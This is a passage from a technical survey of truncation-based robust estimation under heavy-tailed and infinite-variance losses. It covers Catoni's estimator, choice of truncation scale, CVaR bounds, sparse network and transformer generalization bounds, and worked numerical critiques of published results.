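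The ordinary average's error shrinks at the same rate in n as the truncated average's, but it grows like a power of 1/eps. Chen and colleagues construct a distribution with mean zero and E|X|^beta = v for which, with probability at least 2 eps, the ordinary average differs from the true mean by almost (v/(3 × n^(beta−1) × eps))^(1/beta). For beta = 1.5, v = 1, a million observations and eps = 10⁻⁶, this expression equals about 48, while the bound on the truncated average's error is 0.035.

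### Which constant, and whether the rate is optimal

Four groups proposed constants for the envelope. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Statistical Learning under Infinite Variance Assumption*, list them side by side. Besides Chen and colleagues, the proposals come from Stanislav Minsker, from Kyungjae Lee and colleagues, who work on bandits, and from Clifford Lam and Wenyu Cheng. The last two formulas look different but are equal:

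C = (beta − 1)^(beta−1) × (2 − beta)^(1−beta/2) × beta^(−beta/2).

| Envelope | C at beta = 1.2 | at 1.5 | at 1.8 | Error bound (beta = 1.5, n = 1,000,000, M = 1, eps = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.024 |
| Minsker | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.444 | 0.022 |
| Lee and colleagues; Lam and Cheng | 0.594 | 0.439 | 0.420 | 0.018 |

*Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* proves that no psi fits within the envelope if C is any smaller. The envelope's upper bound stays at or above its lower bound only if (1 + C|x|^beta)² − x² is at least 1 for every x. At beta = 1.5 and the smallest C, the two bounds touch at x = ±sqrt(3), so every psi that fits equals about 1.32 at sqrt(3).

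Larger constants allow simpler functions. At beta = 1.5, clipping the losses at 0.9s fits inside Chen and colleagues' envelope, so plain clipping increases the error bound by at most about a third compared with the best psi. Clipping never fits inside Catoni's original envelope, because log(1 + x + x²/2) is below x for positive x.

The rate is optimal. As with finite variance, the proof compares two distributions, one with a small probability p on a value c and the other with p on −c. The largest c that the moment bound allows now satisfies p × c^beta = M, so pc equals M^(1/beta) × p^((beta−1)/beta), which is the rate above when p is of order log(1/eps)/n. Van Parys and Zwart also prove that the constant K belonging to the smallest C, which is 1.09 at beta = 1.5, is the best any estimator can achieve at high confidence.

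If the loss has barely more than a finite mean, they find that the error shrinks no faster than a negative power of log n. They also recall that the median of means reaches the rate n^(−(beta−1)/beta) even when beta and M are unknown. In the example, the bound they quote for it is 0.30, about 17 times the best bound.

As with finite variance, solving an equation for the centre replaces the raw moment with v = E|X − m|^beta. The proof is harder because E|X − theta|^beta has no exact formula in terms of v and m − theta. Chen and colleagues bound it by 2^(beta−1) × (v + |m − theta|^beta) and get a final constant of 1.92 at beta = 1.5 for large n. Fang and colleagues use the smallest C but lose more in later steps and end with 2.91 at their suggested setting, so the proof affects the constant more than the envelope does here.

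### Choosing a predictor

Chen and colleagues also extend Zhang and Zhou's truncated absolute-error regression to infinite variance. Xu and colleagues carry the argument over to many other losses. They allow any function lambda(|x|) in place of x²/2, provided that it satisfies three conditions:

- It grows faster than |x|.
- Multiplying x by a small t multiplies lambda by at most some f(t) that is much smaller than t.
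- lambda(x + y) is at most a constant times lambda(x) + lambda(y).

For |x|^beta/beta, f(t) is t^beta and the constant is 2^(beta−1).

The predictor's d weights, w, lie in a ball of radius r. Moving the weights by a distance u may change the loss on a data point by at most uH, where H can depend on the data point but must have a finite moment of order beta. For every w in the ball, E[loss^beta] must be at most M. The estimator ŵ minimizes the truncated risk plus a ridge penalty.

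The proof is Zhang and Zhou's net argument with a new exponent. For a member w′ of a net of N weight vectors at resolution u, the moment of order beta of (loss of w′) − uH is at most 2^(beta−1) × (M + u^beta × E[H^beta]). If w* denotes the best weights, the argument gives, with probability at least 1 − 2 delta,

R(ŵ) − R(w*) ≤ (1 + 2^(beta−1)) × M/(beta × s^(beta−1)) + s log(N/delta²)/n + 2u E[H] + 2^(beta−1) × u^beta × E[H^beta]/(beta × s^(beta−1)) + penalty at w*.

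For u = 1/n, log N is at most d log(1 + 2rn), and the terms containing H become negligible. Choosing the best s then gives a rate of (d log(n)/n)^((beta−1)/beta). With d = 10, n = 10,000, M = r = 1, beta = 1.5 and delta = 0.01, the bound is about 0.57. Zhang and Zhou's bound for a finite second moment is 0.27 in the same setting.

The theorem's conditions on the data depend on the loss. For logistic regression, where the output is 0 or 1, H is at most twice the length of the input, so the input must have a finite moment of order beta. Quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the output, requires the same condition on the input and also a moment condition on the loss. For negative binomial regression, a model for counts, the product of input and output must also have a finite moment of order beta.

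Zhang and Zhou's result for the absolute loss with bounded inputs shows that infinite variance of the loss does not always slow learning. The slower rate matters when the inputs are heavy-tailed, the case Xu and colleagues emphasize.

Fang and colleagues remove the log n factor for the predictor that minimizes Catoni's root-finding estimate, if the chaining sums for the class are finite. They choose a psi for which |psi(x) − psi(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^(beta/2). The squared difference of two truncated losses is then at most a constant times |x − y|^beta, which has a finite mean even though the losses have infinite variance. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies again. For the squared loss, their bound still contains a power of 1/delta, as in the theorem of Brownlees and colleagues.

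### The average of the worst losses

An insurer may care more about its costliest members than about the average one. The *conditional value-at-risk* at level a is the mean of the worst fraction a of the losses. For American medical bills in 2023 it was $72,918 at a = 0.05. It also equals the smallest value over t of

t + E[(loss − t)₊]/a,

which turns it into an ordinary expectation with one extra parameter to optimise.

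Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume non-negative losses with E[loss^beta] ≤ M. They clip at B = (Mn)^(1/beta). The bias from clipping is then at most M^(1/beta) × n^(−(beta−1)/beta)/(beta − 1). The variance of the clipped loss is at most M × B^(2−beta), so both terms in Bernstein's inequality are of the same order as the bias. Up to a term for the complexity of the class, the excess risk is at most

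(1/a) × (1/(beta − 1) + sqrt(8 log(1/delta)) + (2/3) log(1/delta)) × M^(1/beta) × n^(−(beta−1)/beta).

They prove that no method can improve on the dependence on a and n. For a = 0.05, beta = 1.5, M = 1 and delta = 0.01, the formula gives 2.2 at a million observations and 10.3 at 10,000. The conditional value-at-risk can't exceed M^(1/beta) × a^(−1/beta), which is 7.4 here, so the bound is informative only at the larger of these two sample sizes.

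Mulumudi and colleagues also state a bound with log(1/delta) for the unclipped estimate, which can't be right in general. If a loss of (Mn/delta)^(1/beta) has probability delta/n and every other loss is zero, the sample contains the large loss with probability about delta. The estimate is then too high by roughly (1/a) × M^(1/beta) × n^(−(beta−1)/beta) × delta^(−1/beta). At delta = 10⁻⁶ and beta = 1.5, delta^(−1/beta) is 10,000. Another of their theorems also suggests the bound is wrong, because it shows that a single observation can reverse the choice between two predictors with a probability that shrinks only polynomially.

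*Expected shortfall* is another name for the same quantity. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) studies how to estimate it with deep networks, and one of the proofs combines truncation with networks whose outputs are uniformly bounded.

### Sparse deep networks

A deep network usually has more weights than there are observations, which makes the rate (d log(n)/n)^((beta−1)/beta) useless. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the network to at most S non-zero weights. A net for this class covers an S-dimensional ball for each choice of S non-zero weights, so log N is at most about S × log((1 + 2rn) × e × d/S). The total number of weights, d, matters only through its logarithm, and the rate is roughly (S log(n)/n)^((beta−1)/beta).

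Their estimator adds an *elastic net* penalty, which is the ridge penalty plus a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the theorem, however, the sparsity comes from the restriction to S non-zero weights, and the penalty only adds to the error. Minimizing the penalized loss by gradient steps doesn't enforce this restriction.

For a network, H contains the factor W^L, where L is the depth and W bounds how much any layer can stretch a vector, so the published constant grows exponentially with depth. A finer net with resolution 1/(n × W^L) would avoid this exponential growth but would add L log W to the logarithm for each non-zero weight.

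The network must also be able to approximate the true function. Xu and colleagues assume that this function is smooth on a bounded cube, which fits poorly with heavy-tailed inputs because no bounded cube contains all of them. They argue that practitioners usually rescale inputs to a bounded interval. But bounded inputs have finite moments of every order, which makes the condition on the inputs trivial.

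### Experiments with regression and networks

In their first simulation, Xu and colleagues fit logistic regressions to inputs that are the sum of a Gaussian vector and a noise vector. The noise is either Pareto, with a tail parameter between 1.6 and 6.01, or uniform. They draw the true weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the scale and penalty by cross-validation. One competing method uses no truncation, and another uses the function s × log(1 + x/s). The table shows the estimated weights' average distance from the true weights over 100 repetitions, for 100 uncorrelated inputs and 200 observations.

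| Noise in the inputs | Envelope with beta | s × log(1 + x/s) | No truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, 1.6 (infinite variance) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.53 |
| Pareto, 2.01 | 2.93 | 3.22 | 3.63 |
| Pareto, 6.01 | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.47 |
| uniform, on 30 percent of coordinates | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.95 |

Truncation helps in every row, but the gain is not larger when the tail is heavier. It is about 17 percent at tail parameter 1.6, 18 percent at 6.01 and 25 percent with bounded noise, so something other than heavy tails must account for much of it.

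The errors are also large in absolute terms. Guessing 0.5 for every weight, without using any data, gives a typical error of sqrt(100/12), or 2.89. Under the stated model, the data help so little with Pareto noise because practically all labels are 1. Every noise coordinate is at least 1 and the weights add up to about 50, so the linear score is almost always above 30, and the probability of a label 0 is then below 10⁻¹³.

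Xu and colleagues run experiments on neural networks with elastic-net regularization, trained with and without truncation. One simulation uses 1,000 observations with 100 inputs, and a random network with two hidden layers generates the labels. The other main test uses 50,000 of the 70,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST for training and 10,000 for testing. For this test, Xu and colleagues treat the digit as a number, fit a six-layer network using absolute error as the loss, and add noise to a share of the data.

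| Data | Noise | Variance of noise | beta | Truncated, accuracy | Not truncated, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulated | Pareto, 1.6 | infinite | 1.5 | 81.9% | 74.3% |
| simulated | Pareto, 6.01 | finite | 2.0 | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| simulated | uniform, 30% | finite | 2.0 | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MNIST | Gaussian, 20% | finite | 2.0 | 86.9% | 75.7% |
| MNIST | Gaussian, 80% | finite | 2.0 | 76.1% | 73.0% |
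| MNIST | uniform, 20% | finite | 1.5 | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Pareto 2.01, 20% | finite | 2.0 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| MNIST | Pareto 2.01, 80% | finite | 2.0 | 65.1% | 61.0% |

Truncated training performs better in every comparison, which is some evidence that it is useful in practice but weak evidence for the infinite-variance theory. None of the noise distributions in the MNIST experiments has infinite variance, and the largest gain in those experiments occurs with Gaussian noise, for which the ordinary Chernoff method works. Tuning selected beta = 1.5 only for uniform noise, which is bounded. In the simulation, the accuracy formula averages over the n simulated responses, so it seems to measure the fit to the training data.

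The third data set is the Boston housing data, with 506 districts and 13 inputs. Xu and colleagues use 339 cases for training and validation and 167 for testing. Truncation lowers the mean absolute error from 6.48 to 6.24 for a linear model and from 6.32 to 6.06 for a three-layer network, or about 4 percent each. Both results use the best of ten values of beta, chosen by test error. At the other nine values, the network's gain is between 0.6 and 2.5 percent. The experiment uses only one random split, and all the errors are high for this data set. In the 2018 experiments with truncated losses and SGD, a linear model reached a mean squared error of 23.9 on housing data of the same size, which implies a mean absolute error of at most 4.9.

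### What the bounds say at realistic sizes

No risk can exceed M^(1/beta), so a bound on the excess risk is informative only if it is below that value. For beta = 1.5 and delta = 0.01, the bound of Xu and colleagues is below M^(1/beta) only if n is at least 17.5 times log(N/delta²).

The network in the simulation has layers of 100, 60, 40 and 1 units and therefore about 8,400 weights. The weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so the weight vector has a Euclidean norm of about 53. Without sparsity, the bound becomes informative at about 2.9 million observations, whereas the experiment used 1,000. With sparsity, the bound is informative at 1,000 observations if the network has at most two non-zero weights, but a single path from an input to the output needs three.

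Even this calculation is optimistic, because M must bound the moment for every network in the class, including the worst. Three weight matrices with a combined length of 53 can stretch an input by a factor of up to about 28,000. PAC-Bayes bounds for the same losses only require a bound on the moment averaged over the posterior, and they replace d log n with a KL divergence, so they are more likely to be informative for large networks.

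The approximation step is more demanding still. To match the statistical error, Xu and colleagues need a width of at least the order of

(n/(S × log(ndr)))^(q(2g + 1)(beta − 1)/(g × beta)),

where q is the number of inputs and g the smoothness of the true function. For MNIST q is 784, so with g = 1 and beta = 1.5 the exponent is 784. If n is only twice S × log(ndr), the width must be of order 10²³⁶.

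### Transformers

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, and in each layer every position takes a weighted average of information from all the others. The paper uses *offset Rademacher complexity*, which subtracts a multiple of the squared excess loss, so predictors far from the best one contribute less to it. For bounded inputs, the resulting bounds are of order 1/n, apart from the complexity of the network, and need no separate Bernstein condition.

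The bound for heavy-tailed inputs assumes that the probability of an input longer than x is at most of order x^(−k), for some k above 2. Inputs longer than B are shrunk to length B, and the transformer is trained with a log-truncated loss. A transformer's sensitivity to its input can grow in proportion to the input's length, so the error from shrinking depends on the square of the length. This adds a bias of order B^(2−k). If the rest of the bound grows like B/n, the best B is n^(1/(k−1)) and the rate is n^(−(k−2)/(k−1)), up to logarithms. The published threshold, n^(1/(k−2)), does not lead to the stated rate. For k = 2.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), the same as for a mean with beta = 1.5, although the inputs have finite variance whenever k is above 2.

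In this proof, Li and colleagues use only the fact that the log-truncated loss changes at a bounded rate as the prediction changes, which is also true of the absolute loss without truncation. For multi-layer transformers, they also measure the excess risk in the truncated loss, so their bound omits the difference between the truncated risk and the actual risk.

The dependence on network size is the weakest point of Li and colleagues' bounds. They assume that log N is of order r × log(1/u) at resolution u for a weight matrix of rank r. But a rank-r matrix that maps vectors of length q to vectors of length q has about 2rq free numbers, and at fine resolutions log N grows with all of them. For a network with 12 layers of three such matrices, q = 768, r = 64, a million training sequences and a logarithm of 20, the complexity term before constants is about 0.05 under their assumption and about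 70 when all the free numbers are counted. Several of their other bounds, including those based on matrix norms, take the logarithm of a quantity that is already log N. Without this extra logarithm, the rate of the norm-based bounds slows from nearly 1/n to n^(−1/3), even for bounded inputs.

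## Choosing the truncation scale (2012–2026)

The bound for Catoni's root-finding estimator has a bias term of about v/(2s) and a fluctuation term of about sL/n, where L = log(1/eps). These balance at s = sqrt(nv/(2L)), so the best scale depends on the confidence level and on the variance v, which is rarely known. No single value of s suits every problem, because s has the same unit as the loss, and converting the loss from dollars to cents multiplies the best s by 100. The same problem arises for the truncated risk, with m2 in place of v, and for the PAC-Bayes bounds, with M2 in place of v and KL(rho, nu) + L in place of L.

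### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose we use a guess v′ and set s = sqrt(nv′/(2L)). The two terms become

v/(2s) + sL/n = (1/2) × sqrt(2L/n) × (v/sqrt(v′) + sqrt(v′)).

With r = sqrt(v′/v), this equals sqrt(2vL/n) × (r + 1/r)/2. The first factor is the error at the correct scale, and the second is how much a wrong guess of the variance multiplies it. Guesses that are too large or too small by the same ratio increase the error equally. The error grows by 6 percent if the guess is off by a factor of two, by 25 percent if it is off by a factor of four, and about fivefold if it is off by a factor of a hundred.

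The symmetry holds only to leading order. Catoni's exact bound requires v/s² + 2L/n to be at most 1. For n = 1,000, v = 1 and eps = 10⁻⁶, a guess for v 100 times too large raises the error bound from 0.169 to 0.85, while a guess 100 times too small violates the condition, so the theorem gives no bound. The smallest guess that satisfies the condition is about v/35. If s is far too small and psi is bounded, psi effectively depends only on which side of theta each observation lies, so the estimator approaches the median.

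A wrong confidence level matters less because the scale depends on it only through a logarithm. A scale chosen for eps = 0.01 gives an error bound 15 percent above the best one at eps = 10⁻⁶ and 30 percent above the best one at 10⁻⁹. When the variance is infinite, overestimating the moment loosens the bound more than underestimating it by the same factor. If only the moment of order 1.5 is finite, overestimating it by a factor of 100 multiplies the bound for the averaged estimator by 7.3, while underestimating it by the same factor multiplies the bound by 3.1.

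### Lepski's method

Catoni's first remedy is a general method developed by the statistician Oleg Lepski. It requires only a range that contains the variance, and this range can be very wide.

1. List K candidate variances, with each standard deviation g times the one before.
2. For each candidate w, compute the root-finding estimate as if the variance were w, with eps/K in place of eps. Put an interval of half-width b × sqrt(w) around it, where b = sqrt(2 log(K/eps)/(n − 2 log(K/eps))).
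3. Start with the largest candidate and move down, keeping the points that all intervals so far have in common. Stop just before no point is left.
4. Return the midpoint of the remaining set.

To see why this works, let w be the smallest candidate that is at least v. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − 2 eps, the intervals for w and all larger candidates contain the mean m. The procedure therefore does not stop before it reaches w, so the returned estimate also lies in the interval for w. The estimate and m are then at most 2b × sqrt(w) apart, which is at most 2gb × sqrt(v).

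In Catoni's example, the standard deviation may be anywhere from 1/100 to 100 times a reference value and g is 1.05, which requires 191 candidates. For n = 1,000, v = 1 and eps = 10⁻⁶, the error bound is 0.42, about 2.5 times the bound for a known variance. Using the reference value as the guess could make the bound 50 times the known-variance bound.

Lepski's method is worth using only at high confidence. With 500 observations and v = 1, its error bound at 90 percent confidence is 0.39, whereas Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.14 for the ordinary average. The two bounds are about equal at 99 percent. Above that level, the worst-case error of the average grows rapidly, while Lepski's bound hardly changes.

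The user can't compute the bound, because it contains the unknown variance v. Catoni stresses that adapting to the variance is easier than estimating it, because estimating it at any predictable rate would require further assumptions about the distribution.

### Bounded kurtosis and cross-validation

If the kurtosis is at most a known number kappa, we can estimate the variance and compute an interval from the data. Catoni splits the sample into small blocks, computes the usual variance within each block, and combines the results through psi. With n = 10,000, kappa = 3 and a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the blocks have 9 observations each and the estimate is within about 11 percent of the true variance. By the formula for a wrong guess, an error of that size widens the interval by about 0.1 percent. At kappa = 30, the theorem requires more than 14,500 observations.

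The estimated scale depends on the same data as the mean, so the proof for a fixed scale does not apply. To handle this dependence, Catoni adds a little random noise to the scale and uses a PAC-Bayes inequality, as he did when he re-centred the data without splitting the sample. For large n, the error bound approaches sqrt(2v log(1/eps)/n), the same bound as when the variance is known.

*Cross-validation* fits the model with several scales on part of the data and keeps the scale with the smallest error on the rest. It is the usual choice in experiments, but the theorems do not cover it. It is also poorly suited to estimating a single mean. The average squared distance from an estimate to the held-out observations is their variance plus the squared distance from the estimate to their average, so cross-validation picks the estimate closest to that average. A single extreme held-out observation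 can then determine the scale. Scoring the candidates with a robust loss reduces this danger, but that loss also has a scale to choose.

### Solving for the mean and the scale together

In November 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Free Catoni Type Joint Robust Estimation*, proposed solving two equations for the mean theta and the standard deviation sigma at once:

sum over i of psi₁(a₁ × (Xᵢ − theta)/sigma) = 0,

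sum over i of psi₂(a₂ × ((Xᵢ − theta)²/sigma² − 1)) = 0.

The first equation is Catoni's, with truncation scale sigma/a₁, where a₁ = sqrt(2L/n). The second matches sigma² to the squared deviations after truncation. If psi₁ and psi₂ were the identity, the solution would be the sample mean and standard deviation. The squares have heavier tails than the data, so psi₂ satisfies the envelope with |x|^beta/beta, and a₂ = (L/n)^(1/beta).

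The theorem assumes a finite moment of order 2 × beta, for some beta between 1 and 2, so slightly more than a finite variance is enough. For large n, with probability at least 1 − 6 eps, the equations have a solution whose theta is within

sigma × (1 + c × (L/n)^((beta−1)/beta)) × sqrt(2L/n)

of the mean, where sigma here is the true standard deviation. The proof draws a rectangle around the true values. With high probability, the first sum is positive along the left side and negative along the right, and the second is positive along the bottom and negative along the top. A two-dimensional version of the intermediate value theorem, due to Poincaré and Miranda, then places a solution inside. It does not rule out other solutions elsewhere. The constants are also very large. For standard Gaussian data at eps = 0.01, the proof needs at least 1.5 million observations.

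The simulations use 500. For data from a skewed t-distribution with finite moments only up to order 2.1, the average error over 1,000 samples was 0.128 for the sample mean, 0.115 for the joint estimator, and, for Catoni's estimator, 0.116 with the true variance and 0.121 with the sample variance. All four agreed on Gaussian data. The method extends to linear regression, where the table shows the average distance from the true weights with five inputs. The adaptive Huber method sets its cutoff from the least-squares residuals.

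| Noise | Least squares | Adaptive Huber | Joint estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Student-t, 2.1 | 0.270 | 0.206 | 0.187 |
| symmetric Pareto, 2.1 | 0.488 | 0.333 | 0.276 |
| symmetric Burr, 2.1 | 0.225 | 0.155 | 0.132 |

"Tuning-free" is a slight exaggeration, because the user still supplies eps and beta. In the heavy-tailed simulations, Li and colleagues set beta to 1.045, just under half the true tail parameter. In the regressions, they also chose multipliers for a₁ and a₂ by cross-validation. All the regression noise is symmetric, so truncating it does not bias the weights.

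### One estimator for all confidence levels

All these methods take eps as an input. Devroye and colleagues prove that no single estimator can have sub-Gaussian deviations at every confidence level at once if the variance v is finite but otherwise unknown. For any constant C, no estimator can keep the probability that its error exceeds C × sqrt(v(1 + log(1/delta))/n) at or below delta for every delta down to some minimum.

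Their proof uses Poisson distributions. To illustrate the idea with C = sqrt(2), suppose each loss is 0 or, rarely, 1, and a large sample contains exactly 30 ones. If the expected number of ones is 30, this sample is typical, and the guarantee at delta = 0.03 requires an estimate of at least 13/n. If the expected number is 0.03, the sample has probability about 10⁻⁷⁸, but the variance is so small that even the guarantee at delta near 10⁻⁷⁸ requires an estimate below 4/n. An estimator that takes delta as an input can return a different estimate for each level, but one that must work at both levels has to return a single estimate, which cannot meet both requirements.

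A single estimator can still work for all delta down to about exp(−n/2), with C = 23.8R, if the standard deviation is known up to a factor R. Symmetry or a bound on a standardized moment of order above 2 can replace knowledge of the variance, but C is then about 885. With bounded kurtosis, C approaches sqrt(2), but slowly. It is still about 1.8 for a million observations, kurtosis 3 and delta down to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

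Most of these constructions resemble Lepski's method, with confidence levels in place of variances. They compute a confidence interval for each delta = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then intersect the intervals, starting from the widest, for as long as they share a point. This loses a factor of 1.54 and requires intervals that can be computed from the data, which is not possible when the variance is known only to be finite.

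### The constant sqrt(2) without the variance

For a single confidence level, an unknown variance costs nothing in the limit. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, prove that their estimator has an error of at most (1 + o(1)) × sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n) with probability at least 1 − delta for every distribution with finite variance. It has three steps:

1. Compute a rough centre c by the median of means, with log(1/delta) blocks.
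2. Find the number a for which the sum of min(a(Xᵢ − c)², 1) equals log(1/delta)/3.
3. Return c plus the average of (Xᵢ − c) × (1 − min(a(Xᵢ − c)², 1)).

The minimum in the second step is the fraction of each observation to discard. At delta = 10⁻⁶, these fractions add up to 4.6 observations for any n.

This method is nearly Catoni's truncation with the scale set from the data. If no observation reaches the cap of 1, then a is log(1/delta)/(3nw), where w is the average squared distance from c, and the third step reduces a deviation x by x³ × log(1/delta)/(3nw). Catoni's psi reduces it by about x³/(6s²), which is x³ × log(1/delta)/(3nv) at his best scale. The two reductions agree except that w, which is computed from the data, replaces the unknown v. The cap prevents one enormous observation from inflating the scale, which could happen if we used the sample variance instead.

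Lee and Valiant explain the factor of one third with rare events. If we expect 100 of them, the counts at least a millionth as likely as the most likely one run from 52 to 156. The midpoint of this range is 104 rather than 100 because the Poisson distribution is skewed. They approximate the shift as log(1/delta)/3, which is 4.6 for delta = 10⁻⁶, so they estimate the expected number from a count k as k − log(1/delta)/3. The correction depends on delta, which also shows why the estimator needs delta as an input.

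The o(1) term vanishes only as both delta and log(1/delta)/n go to zero, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for n = 1,000, although Catoni's result for a known variance does. The theorem's guarantee also contains v, so it doesn't provide a confidence interval.

### How much the choice of psi matters

Catoni's envelope gives the same bounds for every psi inside it. Van Parys and Zwart's convex analysis from June 2026 leaves nearly as much freedom in choosing psi. For a given variance v and error margin eta, their optimal upper and lower bounds on psi touch at only two points, x = ±sqrt(v + eta²), which lie just beyond one standard deviation when eta is small. Every non-decreasing function between the bounds has the same worst-case exponential rate. The hardest distributions for such an estimator take only two values, so heavy tails are no longer the worst case.

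The optimal psi's improvement over Catoni's envelope depends on the acceptable error. For an error of one standard deviation, it needs about 17 percent fewer observations to reach the same failure probability. For a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs 0.25 percent fewer. The optimal psi still depends on v, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the scale.

The choice of psi does matter on particular distributions. In simulations with the joint estimator and a tail parameter of 2.1, Li and colleagues found that the narrowest psi gave the smallest errors on symmetric data, while the widest gave the smallest errors on asymmetric data. The narrowest psi reduces fluctuations the most, but it also adds the most bias on skewed data. They suggest judging symmetry from the gap between the mean and median, and using the average of the two functions if nothing is known.

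### Gaussian-style intervals

At moderate confidence, users commonly report an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In February 2026, Cai and colleagues described when this is justified for Catoni's estimator. A *Berry–Esseen bound* limits the difference between an estimator's distribution function and the Gaussian one. With a finite third moment, the bound is of order 1/sqrt(n) around u, the value the truncated equation targets. Around the true mean, the bound has an extra term of order sqrt(nv)/s. At Catoni's scale this term is sqrt(2L), which does not shrink as n grows, so their theorem requires s to grow faster than sqrt(n).

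That requirement is stricter than necessary for a fixed distribution. Since psi(x) is close to x − x³/6, the bias is roughly the skewness times L/(3n) standard deviations. For skewness 2, n = 1,000 and eps = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.009 standard deviations, or about 0.3 standard errors, and it shrinks relative to the standard error as n grows. Even if only the variance is finite, the bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the standard error, but no single sample size is large enough for all distributions.

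Cai and colleagues also treat the version that sets the scale from the sample standard deviation, which practitioners would probably use. Their *moderate deviation* results bound the relative error of tail probabilities. With a finite third moment and a large enough s, these results apply up to a constant times n^(1/6) standard errors. For n = 1,000, n^(1/6) is 3.2, which corresponds to a one-sided probability of about 0.0008. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to 4.8 standard errors, so Catoni's own bound is safer at that level.

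### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the mean at once with high probability. Cai and colleagues list Wang and Ramdas's work of 2023 among the extensions of Catoni's estimator in this direction. The basic construction follows from the envelope and Ville's inequality. The process

exp(sum over i ≤ t of psi((Xᵢ − m)/s) − tv/(2s²))

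is a supermartingale, and so is its mirror image with −psi. With probability at least 1 − 2 eps, the sum therefore stays within tv/(2s²) + L of zero at every t. At each t, the values of m that satisfy this form an interval, because psi is non-decreasing. Its half-width is about v/(2s) + sL/t.

If we choose s for a planned sample size N, the interval at size t is wider than the best interval for that size by the factor (r + 1/r)/2, where r is now sqrt(t/N). Stopping at 100 times the planned size therefore widens the interval by the same factor of five as a hundredfold mistake in the variance. For v = 1 and eps = 10⁻⁶, a scale chosen for N = 1,000 gives a half-width of 0.166 at 1,000 observations and 0.084 at 100,000. If the scale instead grows like the square root of the observation's index, the half-widths are about 0.24 and 0.03. The best fixed-size interval at 100,000 has a half-width of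 0.017.

Van Parys and Zwart point out that their guarantee holds if each observation has mean m and variance at most v given the past, even if the observations are not independent. By Ville's inequality, the failure probability they prove at sample size n then also covers every later sample size at the same error margin.

### From one mean to a class of predictors

Lepski's method extends to a finite class if we apply it to each predictor's losses and divide eps by the number of predictors times the number of candidate variances. For 100 predictors, n = 1,000, variances of at most 1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound on the excess risk is 0.70, compared with 0.26 when the variance bound is known in advance. A union bound over the predictors also works for Lee and Valiant's estimator. The standard PAC-Bayes argument for infinite classes doesn't apply directly to either estimator, because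 neither is a plain average of transformed losses. For infinite classes, a grid of scales handles the unknown KL divergence, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds for truncated losses, but M2 still has to come from outside the data.

The kurtosis assumption becomes much stronger. It has to hold for every predictor's loss, and with the squared loss, finite kurtosis requires the prediction error to have a finite eighth moment.

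Joint estimation extends to linear regression because the noise has the same variance whatever the weights, whereas in general risk minimisation the variance of the loss depends on the predictor. Li and colleagues bound the distance from the true weights by a constant times sigma × sqrt(d log(d/eps)/n), but the constant depends on the length of the longest input vector, which typically also grows with d. Cai and colleagues prove a Berry–Esseen bound for Catoni-type regression with an error term of order d × (length of the longest input vector)³/sqrt(n). With ten uncorrelated input features of variance 1, and ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only after about 100,000 observations.
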